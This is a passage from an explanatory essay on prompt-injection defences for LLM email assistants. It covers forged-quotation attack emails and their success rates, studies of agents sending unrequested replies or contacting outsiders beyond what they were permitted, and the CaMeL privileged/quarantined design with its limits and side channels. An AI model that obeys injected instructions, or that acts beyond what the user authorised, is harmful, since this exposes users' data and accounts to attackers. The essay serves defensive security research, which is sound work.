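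The original emails worked in 0.67% of scenarios (one in 150), and the revised ones worked in 96.7%. In the most common method, the attacker forged an earlier message from the user and placed it below the new email. In the forged message, she casually mentioned that her assistant handled such replies. Claude had identified a plain claim of permission as an injection, but it treated the forged quotation as the user's own words. The emails written against Claude also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

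These results show a serious weakness, but not the unavoidable one described in the theorem. The user had asked for a summary, so the assistant could have done what she asked without sending anything. It could also have recognized the quotation as part of a stranger's email and treated it that way. The system prompt made the attack easier by telling the assistant to act on its own judgement without asking the user first. A better-trained model could presumably resist most of these emails.

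### Three aims of a defence

How much either argument matters depends on what the developer wants the model to do with instructions it finds in data. Here are three possible aims, applied to the email about the meeting:

| Aim | What the assistant does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore injected text | Answers as if the email contained no request | The user may not learn that anyone asked |
| Process the text without obeying it | Tells the user that the client wants to meet on Friday | She has to move the meeting herself |
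| Obey only what the user's request authorises | Moves the meeting if she has delegated such changes | The assistant must judge whether the request is genuine |

The argument from a single sequence applies to all three aims, because each requires the model to keep track of which text is data. The argument from context applies mainly to the third. If an assistant never acts on requests in emails, a false request cannot trick it into moving a meeting, though it could still pass false information to the user.

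Chen and colleagues trained their SecPO models to ignore injected text, but did not address instructions that fit the user's request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separating instructions from data as an open research problem, to be solved "if attainable". It adds that a more nuanced policy would have to identify new instructions in the data and then decide whether to follow them.

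Training a model to resist injections can make it less safe in other ways. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked Llama 3.3 70B and its Meta-SecAlign version to summarise emails and report anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed the 4,300 injections, which people had written for an earlier competition, but the original Llama reported 89.8% of them and the trained version 54.6%. In a separate test, users asked only for a summary of emails that invited a reply. Llama wrongly sent a reply about half the time, and the Meta-SecAlign version did so at least 85% of the time. These emails contained none of the obvious tricks in Meta-SecAlign's training data, so the model had apparently not learned to check what the user had authorised.

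Users can make that judgement easier by stating limits. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a task the agent was allowed to do with a request to contact an outsider, which it wasn't allowed to do. GPT-5.4 contacted the outsider in 34% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that external messages needed her approval, both rates fell to zero, and GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%.

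### The comparison with people

OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams suggests a reply to both arguments. Scams deceive employees too, but companies still let them read email and make payments. Companies limit what each employee can do, require a second signature for large sums and accept some losses. On this view, a developer should aim for a low risk, even if zero risk is provably impossible.

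The reply is strongest against the argument from context, because that argument applies equally to people. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian instructed the model that wrote their original emails to produce text that "would fool a careful human reader". The reply is weaker against failures that no person would share, such as obeying an order because a nonsensical string of tokens follows it. An attacker can also rehearse thousands of times on an exact copy of an open-weight model, which is impossible with an employee. Even if the average risk for language models is low, the losses could therefore come all at once, when an attack that works on one copy reaches the others.

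### CaMeL and other limits on a hijacked model

Software can limit what a model can do, much as employers limit what employees can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that a carefully designed system may remain secure even if the model inside it is vulnerable. The best-known such design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes CaMeL as dividing the work between a privileged model, which reads only trusted instructions, and a quarantined model, which handles untrusted data. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, enforces the rules.

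Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the client's latest email and move their meeting to the day he suggests. CaMeL would handle this roughly as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the request, but not the email, and writes a short program. The program finds the email, extracts the day and changes the calendar.
2. The interpreter runs the program and passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as "Friday".
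3. The interpreter labels this value with its source and with who is allowed to see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might forbid sending a private document to an address that came from an email.

If the email also contains an order to forward the sales figures, the quarantined model may well try to obey it. But the model has no way to send anything, and the program has no step that forwards files. The system decides what to do before it reads the untrusted text, as with a parameterised query. The guarantee depends only on a correct interpreter and suitable policies, not on either model's resistance to injection, so the argument from a single sequence doesn't apply to CaMeL.

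The argument from context still applies to CaMeL. CaMeL can't verify that the client wants to meet on Friday, just as a parameterised query can't stop a visitor from typing somebody else's name. An attacker who can't add an action can still supply a false value for one the user requested.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a security company, summarise published results in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Two later papers, each promoting a rival design, reported greater drawbacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack when its policies were on, but its utility fell sharply. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. *CapLite* (2026) tested several defences on small models. CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks but used 5.5 times as many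 tokens as CapLite for the same utility. Progent, a less strict defence, completed about 41% of tasks under attack, compared with about 29% for CapLite, but let through 676 attacks.

CaMeL has particular trouble when the steps of a task depend on the data. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the *LLMbda* tests with policies off, the privileged model wrote a program that carried out whatever tool calls the file specified. The program did what the user asked, but it gave control back to whoever had written the file. Agents that operate a screen have a similar problem because they can't know in advance what a page will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to these agents, but attackers could still manipulate what the agent saw, for example with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice.

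Information can also leak through the program's choices. If the program contacts a website only when an email mentions a merger, anyone who can see the website's traffic learns something about the email. CaMeL's developers demonstrated such side channels. The labels can also be wrong from the start if an attacker persuades the user to paste malicious text into her request.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that most results for such systems come from static attacks, the kind of test that StruQ and Meta-SecAlign had passed before adaptive attackers defeated them. In their own test with a small Qwen model, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but it was a single handwritten template. Narisetty and colleagues know of no independent programme that has tested CaMeL and similar systems against a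 full range of adaptive attacks.

Developers can apply the same principle without implementing CaMeL. David C recommends that a model have only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. While reading the client's email, the assistant could then propose Friday to the user, as the client could, but could not change her calendar.
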